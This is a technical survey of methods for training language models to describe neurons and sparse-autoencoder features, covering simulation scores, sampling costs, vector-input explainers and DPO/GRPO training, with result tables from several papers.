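Choi and colleagues ran the procedure twice. They first sampled 50 descriptions from prompted GPT-4o-mini for each side of 2,000 random neurons, about 200,000 in total. They kept the best-scoring description for each side and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the resulting 4,000 for one pass through the data.

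Choi and colleagues then sampled the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini 25 times for each side of all 458,752 neurons. The best-scoring descriptions make up the published database. Finally, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, on the database's descriptions of 8,000 random neurons. They call both rounds of training distillation, a term for training one model on another's output, but in the first round GPT-4o-mini learned from a selection of its own descriptions.

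The small Llama explainer scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini it had learned from. But the database contains GPT-4o-mini's descriptions, because the researchers could generate descriptions faster through OpenAI's service than by running Llama on their own GPUs.

Average scores in the database fall from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rise. The prompted GPT-4o-mini and the Llama explainer produce the same pattern on a sample of 2,000 neurons, so it probably comes from the neurons, the texts or the simulator rather than a weakness in one explainer. In most layers the most common scores are near or above 0.5, whereas in OpenAI's 2023 work they were near 0. The subject model, the texts and the simulator also changed, so training the explainer accounts for only part of the difference. The scores form two separate clusters in layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, so these layers seem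 to contain one group of neurons that the method describes well and another that it describes poorly.

### Returns from more samples

Choi and colleagues also measured how the best score grows with the number of samples, using prompted GPT-4o-mini on 2,000 neurons. The average followed a power law that levels off, which has the general form

$$S(k) = S_\infty - c\,k^{-b}.$$

$S_\infty$ is the level the curve approaches, and $c$ and $b$ are positive constants. Each doubling of *k* shrinks the remaining distance to $S_\infty$ by the same proportion, so the first few samples help most. If $b$ were 0.5, for example, going from 1 sample to 4 would halve the distance, and going from 4 to 16 would halve it again. The researchers fitted the curve to the results for up to 25 samples, and it correctly predicted the averages for 26 to 50. Researchers can therefore use a small run to estimate how many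 samples are worth generating in a large one.

With 50 samples, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored as well as the prompted version would have with about 150. The neurons in this test were not in the explainer's training data, so the improvement carried over to new neurons. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to Llama brought a much smaller gain.

The best of 50 descriptions from the fine-tuned explainer was as good as the best of 150 from the original model, so fine-tuning usefully cut the number of samples needed to a third. If the explainer had learned to write a best-of-50 description every time, its best of 50 would have matched the original model's best of 2,500. The shortfall isn't surprising, because selection tests each candidate against real activations on real texts, while the explainer has to write its description from 10 to 20 exemplars without seeing any test results. It can learn general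 habits, such as quoting the active tokens, but it can't learn which description will score best in each new case. Getting most of the benefit of selection therefore still requires sampling and scoring descriptions after training.

The fitted curves for the fine-tuned explainers also level off at higher scores than the curves for the models they learned from. Training may therefore let an explainer produce better descriptions, not just the same ones in fewer samples. However, these levels are extrapolated from at most 25 samples, and a curve that fits well in that range may be inaccurate for thousands of samples.

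### Costs

The $0.046 per neuron covers writing and scoring 25 descriptions of each side. Writing the descriptions cost $15,951. Each prompt contained about 2,200 tokens and each description only about 26, so the exemplars accounted for nearly all of that cost, and a shorter prompt would have saved far more than a shorter description.

The published figure leaves out some of the work. Transluce's *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the guide to the project's code, says that collecting the exemplars took around 64 hours on two A100 GPUs. At the rate that Choi and colleagues paid for simulation, this comes to about $230, or 1% of the total. The figure also excludes fine-tuning the explainers and the simulator. But the 200,000 descriptions sampled to train GPT-4o-mini are less than 1% of the 23 million sampled for the database. If the threefold advantage also holds at 25 samples, the untuned model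 would have needed nearly 69 million descriptions to reach the same scores, so the training saved many times what it cost in a single run. The prices are from October 2024, for models that are now old, and are a better guide to the proportions than to today's costs.

### The comparison with a human expert

Bills and colleagues had found people better than GPT-4 at describing neurons, but a year later Choi and colleagues found their explainer better than a person, on a test that favoured the person in some respects. Four people first wrote descriptions of a few neurons. The one with the most consistently high scores, who was also one of the researchers, then described one side of each of 100 random neurons. This expert had the same exemplars as the explainer, could use the simulator's scores to revise descriptions, and scored an average of three descriptions per neuron.

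The researchers then compared the expert's best description of each neuron with the best of 25 from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, on texts that had not been used to choose either.

| Simulator | Explainer's average | Expert's average | Neurons on which the explainer scored higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 | 0.000000004 |
| Prompted Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 | 0.02 |

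The expert was trying to get a high score and had feedback on every attempt, so an average of 0.55 is probably more than a person would get by simply writing down what the exemplars have in common. But the explainer had 25 attempts and the expert had three. The comparison therefore shows that many quick attempts with automatic selection beat a few careful ones, but not whether a single description from the explainer is better than a single one from a person.

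The differences in wording can be slight. For a neuron that is active on texts about reinforcement learning, the explainer wrote "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" and quoted three examples. This description scored 0.83. The expert's description, which also named reinforcement learning and listed seven examples, scored 0.74. A reader would learn much the same from either. Some of the explainer's lead may come from choosing examples that help a simulator predict the activations without telling a person more about the neuron.

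The second simulator was a check on whether the fine-tuned one favoured phrasing from its training data. With it, the explainer's lead shrank only from 0.06 to 0.04, which suggests that familiarity was not the main cause of the lead. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends using different models as explainer and simulator, because a bad description can get a high score if both models misinterpret a term in the same way.

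The Llama explainer's small lead over GPT-4o-mini is less certain, because Choi and colleagues measured it with the fine-tuned simulator, and both that simulator and the explainer started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* warns against a similar arrangement.

### Later uses of the explainer

Transluce published the Llama explainer's weights in October 2024 as *llama_8b_explainer*. Later work has mostly used the explainer and the database as tools, without training new models in the same way.

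For example, *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses the database to study which neurons are active when the model answers ethical questions. It relies on a Transluce tool that uses GPT-4o-mini to condense each description, then groups the condensed versions by similarity and labels each group. The labels could easily omit details that raised a description's score, such as an exact list of word fragments.

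A stricter test of the database is to use its descriptions to find neurons that matter for a particular answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas and identified the 257 neurons that contributed most to the answer. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer.

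One neuron in the "say a capital" group has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Changing this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions in the set. The description led the researchers to an important neuron, but it covers only when the neuron is active, so they had to work out its effect on the answer themselves. The result is also for only one neuron, and the descriptions of the other 234 were less helpful. The researchers say their method still needs better automatic descriptions, among other things.

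A second paper, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), applied the Llama explainer to a kind of data it hadn't trained on. Its exemplars mark the tokens that contributed to activating a group of neurons. These tokens may come much earlier in the text than the token where the neurons are active. The format is the same, so the explainer and the simulator needed no changes. On eight groups from the Dallas question, the best of 20 descriptions averaged 0.774 and a human expert's averaged 0.779, with each ahead on four groups. The explainer thus roughly matched a person on unfamiliar data, although eight groups are too few to detect a small difference. Sampling 20 descriptions instead of 5 improved the scores substantially, so the trained explainer still depended on choosing the best of many descriptions.

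Several of the explainer's descriptions in *ADAG* have faults. One refers to the word "Answer" with the prompt's double curly brackets still around it, and another misspells Louisville. The brackets also appeared in the failed description of the "ab" neuron in 2024, but the selection step rejected that description. The texts in *ADAG* were short questions that differed only in the name of the city, so the explainer may have had little to generalise from.

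*ADAG* also describes how each group affects the model's next token. On this task, the automatic descriptions scored 0.812 and the expert's scored 0.648. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the explainer and the simulator, and interpreting descriptions the same way in both roles may explain some of the gap. Arora and colleagues used the same prompted model to describe which tokens activate groups of neurons in Qwen3 32B, because nobody had fine-tuned an explainer and a simulator for models that split text the way Qwen3 does.

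Other researchers have adopted the sampling and selection but not the training. Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, described the neurons of models that process protein sequences instead of text. They prompted GPT-4.1-nano for several descriptions of each neuron, based on the biological properties of the proteins that activated it most. They then picked the best description using a simulator fine-tuned for the purpose, which predicted a single activation for each protein from the description and the protein's known properties. Leaving the explainer untrained is reasonable when there are fewer neurons to describe, because training then saves less.

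Transluce has since used the pipeline to judge other systems. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained an encoder that reduces Llama's internal state at each token to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and a decoder that answers questions about the model's behaviour from those concepts alone. They used the 2024 method to describe 400 random concepts, choosing between descriptions by simulation score. The average score also helped them decide which version of the encoder to keep, and they then described all of that version's concepts.

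The descriptions play a smaller part in this system than in the 2024 work. The decoder doesn't take them as input, and people use them afterwards to check what an answer was based on. For a question about whether Llama assumed a user was male, the relevant concepts included one for the name "Luis" and one for the token "Jeff". A person can see the connection, but neither description mentions gender. The researchers argue for training on the final task, predicting what the subject model will do, because they can check such predictions directly.

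In November 2026, Transluce's *Research* page listed this broader aim under "Training Models for Oversight", meaning models that specialise in testing other models and answering questions about their behaviour. By January 2026, Transluce had also published several newer explainers for describing features, again based on 8B Llama models.

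## Training an explainer to read a feature's direction

The explainers described so far work from exemplars, which accounted for nearly all of what Choi and colleagues spent on writing descriptions. An explainer can instead be given the feature's vector, usually its decoder direction, without any text that activates the feature. After training, it can describe a new feature from a short fixed prompt. Training it still requires labels, and for SAE features researchers have mostly taken them from the exemplar method.

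### Putting a vector into a prompt

A language model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. Each layer adds to that vector, and the running total is the internal state. Embeddings, internal states and decoder directions therefore all have the same length, 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers can write a prompt with a placeholder word, replace the placeholder's embedding with a decoder direction, and let the model continue the text.

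This sometimes works without training. In a method called SelfIE, the prompt asks what the placeholder means, and the model's answer serves as the description. But the answer depends heavily on the vector's length. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie et al., 2026) gives the example of a feature for code that responds to events such as clicks. At one length, the untrained model described the feature as "a small hill or mound of earth", and at another as a formal meeting. Both answers are fluent, so a reader who didn't already know the feature couldn't tell they were wrong.

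Li and colleagues fine-tune the explainer using a prompt that asks what kinds of input activate the vector at a given layer, with the vector itself in place of one embedding. They also tried vectors from other components of the subject model, but the explainers performed poorly on those. They suspect that a vector has to be inserted into the same kind of representation it came from. An embedding meets this condition for vectors from the later internal states, because both are part of the same running total.

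If the explainer's internal states are longer or shorter than the subject model's, the vector won't fit. Li and colleagues then multiply it by a matrix $\Pi_\ell$, with a separate matrix for each layer $\ell$ of the subject model. Llama-3.1-70B has states of 8,192 numbers, for example, so its matrices turn 4,096 numbers into 8,192. Training adjusts the matrices together with the explainer, to minimise

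$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p\big(D_i \mid \Pi_{\ell_i}\mathbf{d}_i,\ \ell_i\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, $\ell_i$ is its layer, and $D_i$ is its label. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss from the previous section with a different input, and it does not use simulation scores.

Meng and colleagues leave the embeddings alone and add the direction to the explainer's internal state partway through the network. At the layer that the SAE was trained on, they change the state $\mathbf{h}_s$ at each of the last four tokens of the prompt to

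$$\mathbf{h}'_s = \mathbf{h}_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert},$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the four states. With their default $\alpha = 0.2$, the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical state. They then train only the later layers, which keeps the space that the directions belong to unchanged. The exact strength hardly matters between 0.1 and 1, but at 0.01 their main measure of quality fell from 52.3% to 18.9%.

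Pepper and colleagues change even less, freezing the whole language model and training a small adapter that transforms the vector before it enters the model. The simplest version multiplies the vector by one number and adds a constant vector, $f(\mathbf{d}) = \alpha\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{b}$, and has 4,097 trainable parameters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Li and colleagues used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not been tuned for chat, as their subject model. They took its features from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs, and held back 1,550 for testing, 50 from each of 31 layers. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate how closely each description matched the feature's existing label, and they used a fine-tuned simulator to get a simulation score.

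For the simulation score, Li and colleagues define a vector's activation as its dot product with the internal state, so they can score a description of any vector, even one that isn't an SAE feature. They compute the correlation within each text and then average over texts, instead of pooling all the tokens, so the scores below are not comparable with Choi and colleagues'. All scores below are multiplied by 100.

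| Source of the description | Match with reference label | Simulation: SAE features | Simulation: full states | Simulation: differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random matrices | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
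| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained matrices | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest training feature's label | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B (SelfIE, best of five scales) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Reference labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The nearest-feature method copies the label of the training feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the new feature's direction. Comparing the explainer with this method checks whether the explainer has simply memorised its training data. The trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 11.4 points higher on simulation, so it had learned to do more than look up the nearest label.

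The last two columns test kinds of vectors that the explainers never saw in training. "Full states" are complete internal states from web text, which mix many features. "Differences" come from subtracting the state for one prompt from the state for a matched one, such as a sentence about Paris and the same sentence about Rome. The trained explainer still led on both, but its lead on differences is smaller than it appears in the table. When Li and colleagues restricted the nearest-feature search to the vector's own layer, its score on differences rose from 18.5 to 28.6, which is 3.4 points behind the trained explainer.

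### Whether a model describes itself best

Li and colleagues use these results to argue for privileged access, the hypothesis that a model trained to explain its own internals explains them more accurately than other models trained on the same task. Llama-3.1-8B did better than Qwen3-8B throughout, and better than a model nearly nine times its size that started from random matrices. It also learned from fewer examples: with 1,024 training features per layer, 0.8% of the full set, it reached 71% of its final match with the reference labels, while Qwen reached 35% of its own lower final level. Li and colleagues found a similar advantage when they trained models to predict the effects of interventions.

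An explainer seems to do well when the vector it receives is close in form to its own internal states. This accounts for most of the data more simply than the self-knowledge that the phrase "privileged access" suggests. Llama-3-8B is a different model from Llama-3.1-8B but did equally well. Its internal states have a dot-product similarity of 97% to those of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 0% for Qwen's.

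The two 70B rows in the table also support this account. For the second, Li and colleagues first trained the matrices on ordinary web text to bring the small model's states, after multiplication, as close as possible to the large model's states for the same text. This raised the 70B model's simulation score on SAE features from 39.5 to 45.2, level with the small model's score. On full states, it still scored 16 points lower than the small model. The similarity after this step was only 21%, so poor translation could also explain that gap. Qwen started from a random matrix and had to learn the translation from the labelled examples, which would also make it appear to learn slowly.

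Results on other subject models are mixed. When Li and colleagues repeated the test on features from the Gemma-2-9B base model, the chat-tuned version's match to the reference labels was 57%, against 43% for the base model. Meng and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model describe the features of smaller models in the same family, through a linear map trained on unlabelled text. On their main test set, it did about as well on the 1B model's features as the 1B model did (18.2% against 17.6%), and worse than the 4B model on that model's features (32.8% against 37.6%). Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap on the 1B model's features means little. A larger model's greater ability can apparently make up for the unfamiliar format of another model's features when that model is weak enough.

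### Where the training labels came from

Li and colleagues' explainer scored 45.1 on simulation, higher than the 43.3 for its reference labels, which are the kind of label it learned from. The interpretation of this result depends on how those labels were made.

In describing their method, Li and colleagues define the training label as the description whose simulated activations correlate best with the real ones. Taken literally, this would mean that they chose the labels by simulation score, as Choi and colleagues did. But in the data appendix, they say they downloaded the labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with automatic descriptions, and they don't mention sampling candidates and scoring them. Transluce also describes the training labels as "derived from Neuronpedia" on the model card for the Llama-3-8B explainer.

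Neuronpedia's page for one Llama Scope feature in layer 15 gives the label "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history". GPT-4o-mini wrote the label using OpenAI's 2023 format of tokens paired with activations, and the page lists no scores for it. The same model and format produced the label for a feature in layer 17. Two pages are a tiny sample, but they agree with the appendix. The labels were ready-made, and there is no sign that a simulator selected them.

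Li and colleagues trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels and web text, following Choi and colleagues' recipe. The explainer and the simulator therefore both learned from labels written by the same author.

### How an explainer can outscore its labels

One possibility is that training averages out mistakes in the labels. Suppose that 100 features with similar directions all respond to words of contrast, and that GPT-4o-mini described 60 of them correctly and gave the other 40 a variety of wrong labels. The explainer can't tell from the directions which features were mislabeled, so its most probable description is the correct one for all 100. If a correct label scores 0.60 and a wrong one 0.10, the labels average 0.40 and the explainer's descriptions average 0.60. The mistakes have to vary, because if GPT-4o-mini had made the same mistake on most of the features, the explainer would have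 learned it.

Li and colleagues found direct evidence that many reference labels are wrong. They examined 100 of the explainer's descriptions that GPT-4.1-mini had rated as completely unlike the reference, and attributed the mismatch to the reference label in about 44% of cases and to the explainer in 27%. The rest were judge errors or features that are active too rarely to describe. For example, one feature is active on phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia's label was about computational and algorithmic processes, but the explainer wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". The sample contains only the worst disagreements, however, so it can't show how much of the average gain comes from corrected labels.

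The explainer may instead have learned wording that suits the simulator. The simulator didn't select the labels, so training didn't directly favor such wording. But imitation pushes an explainer towards the most common phrasing in its data, which is also the phrasing the simulator was trained on most. A label with the same content in less common words could score lower.

The 1.8-point gap, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, is small enough for this to matter. The trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the reference labels slightly better than the base model did, but its simulation score was 2.4 points lower than the base model's and also lower than the labels' own score. Two explainers that match the labels about equally well can therefore differ in simulation score by more than 1.8 points.

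The two accounts make different predictions:

- If people sorted the features by whether the reference label was right, averaging would produce gains almost entirely on the features with wrong labels. Favoured wording would also raise scores where the label was already right.
- If someone rewrote the reference labels in the explainer's usual phrasing without changing their content, the gap would close under the wording account and stay open under the averaging account.
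- A simulator from another model family, with no training on Neuronpedia labels, should preserve a gain from better content and shrink one from familiar phrasing.

### Evidence from generation scores

Pepper and colleagues ran something close to the rewriting test, using a generation score instead of a simulation score. They trained adapters on labelled features from an SAE for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and had them describe features held back from training. Each method got six candidate descriptions per feature. The researchers picked the best candidate with one round of scoring, then scored it again on fresh texts so that luck in the first round wouldn't inflate the result.

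| Six candidates from | Texts that activated the feature | Detection score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| The original label, six times | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| The original label and five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| The simplest adapter | 66.8% | 0.760 |
| A slightly larger adapter | 69.7% | 0.747 |
| The untrained model at six scales | 48.1% | 0.538 |

The abstract compares the larger adapter's 70% with the labels' 50%. About half of this gain doesn't require knowing anything more about the feature, because choosing between several paraphrases added 10 points, and paraphrases contain no new evidence. The adapter's further 9 points are harder to explain by phrasing. They favour the averaging account, as does the adapter's lead on detection.

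Individual features show the same pattern. The label for the event-handling feature was "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 51 features shared. The feature activated on 2% of the texts written from that label, and on 100% of those written from the adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code". In the SAE for the 8B model, Pepper and colleagues found 30 features out of 4,541 for which every paraphrase failed on all ten texts while one of the adapter's descriptions succeeded on all ten.

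The gain isn't universal, though. On Llama Scope features, the best adapter only tied with the original labels on detection, with both scoring 0.722. On features of Gemma-2-9B-IT, the best adapter's generation score was 38.9%, no better than the paraphrases' 39.1%.

These experiments also show that much of the training teaches the style of the labels. The added vector $\mathbf{b}$, which is the same for every feature, accounted for about 85% of the best adapter's reduction in loss on Llama Scope labels. When Pepper and colleagues gave that kind of adapter a vector of zeros, it wrote "references to specific locations and their characteristics", which could easily pass for a real Neuronpedia label. A low training loss or a description in the right style is therefore weak evidence that an explainer is using the feature's vector.

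The researchers trained another adapter on labels in capital letters to separate style from content. Its descriptions were almost all in capitals at low scales, where the constant vector dominates, and almost none were at the highest scale. Its generation score was 60.7%, compared with 61.8% for the ordinary adapter, so at least this change of style made little difference to the score.

The generation score is lenient towards narrow descriptions here too. For one feature, every text written from the description "Windows operating system release history and timeline" activated it, but the description scored 0 on detection. Another description, "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology", scored 0.86 on detection, but none of the texts written from it activated the feature. This example is one of the ten most extreme disagreements that Pepper and colleagues found, but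 they expect the tendency to be general. A text also counts as a success if the feature is active anywhere in it, however weakly, so a high score shows only that the description names something that activates the feature.

### Filtering the labels and measuring agreement

Averaging has limited benefit if most of the labels are bad. Before training, Meng and colleagues looked at 200 random features of a Gemma 3 27B SAE on Neuronpedia. For 155 of them, the most strongly activating texts had no coherent pattern. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45 features (11.5% of all 200) and inaccurate for 22.

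Meng and colleagues therefore had another language model, Qwen3-30B, filter the labels. It checked whether the marked tokens in up to 12 excerpts had something specific in common, whether the label was precise, and how many of the excerpts the label fitted. They trained on 12,000 to 48,000 of the pairs that passed. They then measured reference agreement, the share of new features for which the same Qwen model judged that the explainer's description agreed with the existing label.

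The 27B explainer reached 52.3% on features that met the training standard and 56.1% on a set with stricter filtering. On a set drawn from the low-numbered features, which this type of SAE prioritises during its own training, it reached 80.5%. The untrained model scored below 3% on all three sets. Training on just 1,500 labelled features produced most of the improvement, with scores of 36.4%, 41.3% and 74.0%.

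The filter also applies to the test features, so the percentages describe performance only on features with a clear pattern and a good label. Such features were a minority in the sample that Meng and colleagues inspected by hand. The explainer will still complete the sentence "The target concept is:" when given the direction of a feature with no coherent pattern, but the agreement score does not cover those answers.

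The judge is also lenient. It accepts two descriptions as matching if one is a special case of the other or if they have a strong direct association, so "animals" could pass for a feature about border collies.

Agreement with references can't show that an explainer has improved on them, either. For one feature, the token with the highest activation was consistently "forever". Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the explainer wrote "forever". The explainer's answer is more exact, but it can score no higher than a match. Correcting a plainly wrong label even lowers the explainer's score, while repeating the mistake raises it. The first column of Li and colleagues' results has the same limit, because the reference labels score 100 by definition. Simulation and generation scores test descriptions against the subject model's activations, so they can show an improvement,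 provided that a higher score doesn't just reflect a preference of the simulator or of the model that writes the texts.

Meng and colleagues also tried a check that needs no reference labels. They added together two directions, which the explainer had described as "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", and the explainer described the sum as "love of coffee". An explainer that had only memorised a label for each direction would have had no label for the sum. However, they chose which examples to publish and give no success rate.

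## Using the score as a reward in preference and reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues did not use each neuron's lower-scoring descriptions in fine-tuning. Two common methods for tuning chat models can also learn from such descriptions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of outputs and makes each one more or less probable, depending on whether its score is above or below the group's average.

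Preference learning and reinforcement learning both treat the score as a number, so it can come from almost any procedure. *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write formal specifications of programs, gives the example of a compiler's verdict, which ordinary fine-tuning can't use directly. For an explainer, the number could be a simulation score or the activation that a text produces in the subject model.

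### Training on pairs of descriptions

For DPO, developers sample several descriptions of a feature, score them, and pick a better one $D_w$ and a worse one $D_l$. Let $x$ be the explainer's input, which may be a set of exemplars or a decoder direction. Let $\pi_\theta(D \mid x)$ be the probability that the explainer assigns to a description, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(D \mid x)$ the probability from a frozen copy of the explainer as it was before this training. The loss for the pair is

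$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(D_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(D_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of $D_w$ and halves that of $D_l$, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the explainer closer to its starting point, because smaller changes in probability are then enough to lower the loss.

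The loss depends on which description scored higher, but not on the size of the gap. A pair that scored 0.86 and 0.28 counts as much as one that scored 0.30 and 0.28, even though a gap of 0.02 could easily be noise. Developers therefore have to decide how large a gap must be for a pair to be worth using. *InvThink* (2025), a paper on training models to respond more safely, contrasts training only on pairs with GRPO, which compares several samples at once.

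### Weighting every description in a group

In GRPO, the explainer writes a group of $G$ descriptions of the same neuron. If the reward is the simulation score, the simulator gives each description a score $S_i$. The description's advantage is the distance of its score from the group's average $\bar{S}$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \bar{S}}{s}$$

Suppose the five published descriptions of the "ab" neuron formed one group. Their scores were 0.86, 0.28, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.32. The list of word fragments would have an advantage of 1.91, the description about capitalised letters 0.08, and the other three −0.55, −0.67 and −0.77. Training would make the list more probable, barely affect the description about capitalised letters, and make the other three less probable.

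*Think Natively* (2025), on multilingual reasoning, writes out the full objective. With the simulation score as the reward, and the sign reversed to make it a loss, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\!\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the explainer's current probability for description $D_i$ divided by its probability at the time of sampling. The clip function limits this ratio to a narrow range around 1, so that one batch of samples can't change the explainer too much. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which is zero while the explainer matches the starting model and grows as their output probabilities diverge. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) changes only the score, which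 measures how unlikely each response is under a second model.

Some developers leave out the KL penalty. *SpeakRL* (2025), on training models to ask clarifying questions, reports stable training without it. Removing it seems riskier for an explainer, because the penalty discourages the explainer from moving towards wording that means little to people but that a simulator may respond to.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. If the five scores for the "ab" neuron had all been a tenth as large, the advantages would have been the same. A neuron with no good description could therefore influence training as much as one with a very good description, and much of its influence would be noise. To reduce this noise, developers could leave out neurons whose best score falls below some threshold.

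No published system appears to use GRPO with the simulation score as the reward to train an explainer of neurons or features. The cost of scoring is unlikely to be the obstacle. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe a GRPO run for a related kind of explainer. It had 500 updates, each on 256 groups of eight descriptions, for a total of about a million descriptions. Scoring a million descriptions would cost about $230 at the price Choi and colleagues paid to score with their fine-tuned simulator, not counting the training itself.

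The most closely related work applies the idea to a model's behaviour instead of its neurons. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe itself, using a GRPO-style reward for how well each description predicted what the model did. In one experiment, the model had learned to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 40 of these coins, fine-tuning had included flips but never the probability. The researchers then asked the model for those probabilities and rewarded answers under which its own flips were likely. Agreement with the true probabilities, measured by $R^2$, rose from −0.40 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always stating the average. It reached 0.63 on ten coins left out of this training.

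The coins are an easy case because a stated probability has only one interpretation, so wording can't improve the reward. In a second experiment, Pres and colleagues trained the model to write rules in ordinary language about which requests it would refuse. After training, a separate model used those rules to predict refusals with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. This is encouraging for explainers, although predicting a refusal is much simpler than predicting activations token by token.

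### How SAEExplainer chooses its pairs

The most developed example for SAE features is *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026), which used DPO and a form of generation score. It trained explainers for features of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each explainer started as the chat-tuned version of its subject model, and a feature's decoder direction was added to its internal state after the second layer.

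The researchers first trained the explainer on Neuronpedia labels for 10,000 to 40,000 features. The explainer then wrote six candidate descriptions for each of another 5,000 to 10,000 features. A language model wrote four short texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers ran these texts through the subject model. The candidate's reward was the feature's highest activation anywhere in the four texts.

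The researchers dropped features whose best candidate had a low reward or whose candidates all had similar rewards. For each remaining feature, they chose the candidate with the highest reward as the preferred description. As the rejected description, they chose the candidate with the highest reward among those that scored at least a set margin below the preferred one.

Suppose four candidate descriptions have rewards of 40, 34, 20 and 0. With a margin of 30%, the rejected description can have a reward of at most 28. The highest reward within that limit is 20, so the explainer learns to prefer the description with 40 to the one with 20. He and colleagues used a margin of 15%, which would raise the limit to exactly 34, and the explainer would learn to prefer the description with 40 to the one with 34.

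Under the rule, a rejected description fails to activate the feature only if no candidate below the cut-off activates it at all, although the paper's introduction presents rejected descriptions as plausible ones that fail to activate the feature. In the example with the 15% margin, both descriptions strongly activate the feature. Some of the training therefore teaches the explainer which description produces the strongest activation rather than which one is right.

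After one round of DPO, the improved explainer wrote new candidates, mostly for the same features, and the researchers built new pairs for a second round. For the 8B and 9B models, the warm-up and each DPO round took about an hour on a single A100 GPU. Building the pairs took three to four hours per round.

### Gains over existing labels

The paper's main measure is generative accuracy. A language model writes ten sentences from a description, and generative accuracy is the share that raise the feature's activation above half of its highest value recorded on Neuronpedia. The table gives average percentages over 300 new features per layer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the default labels, which also served as the warm-up data, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the others.

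| Subject model and layer | Default label | GPT-5 label | Claude label | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

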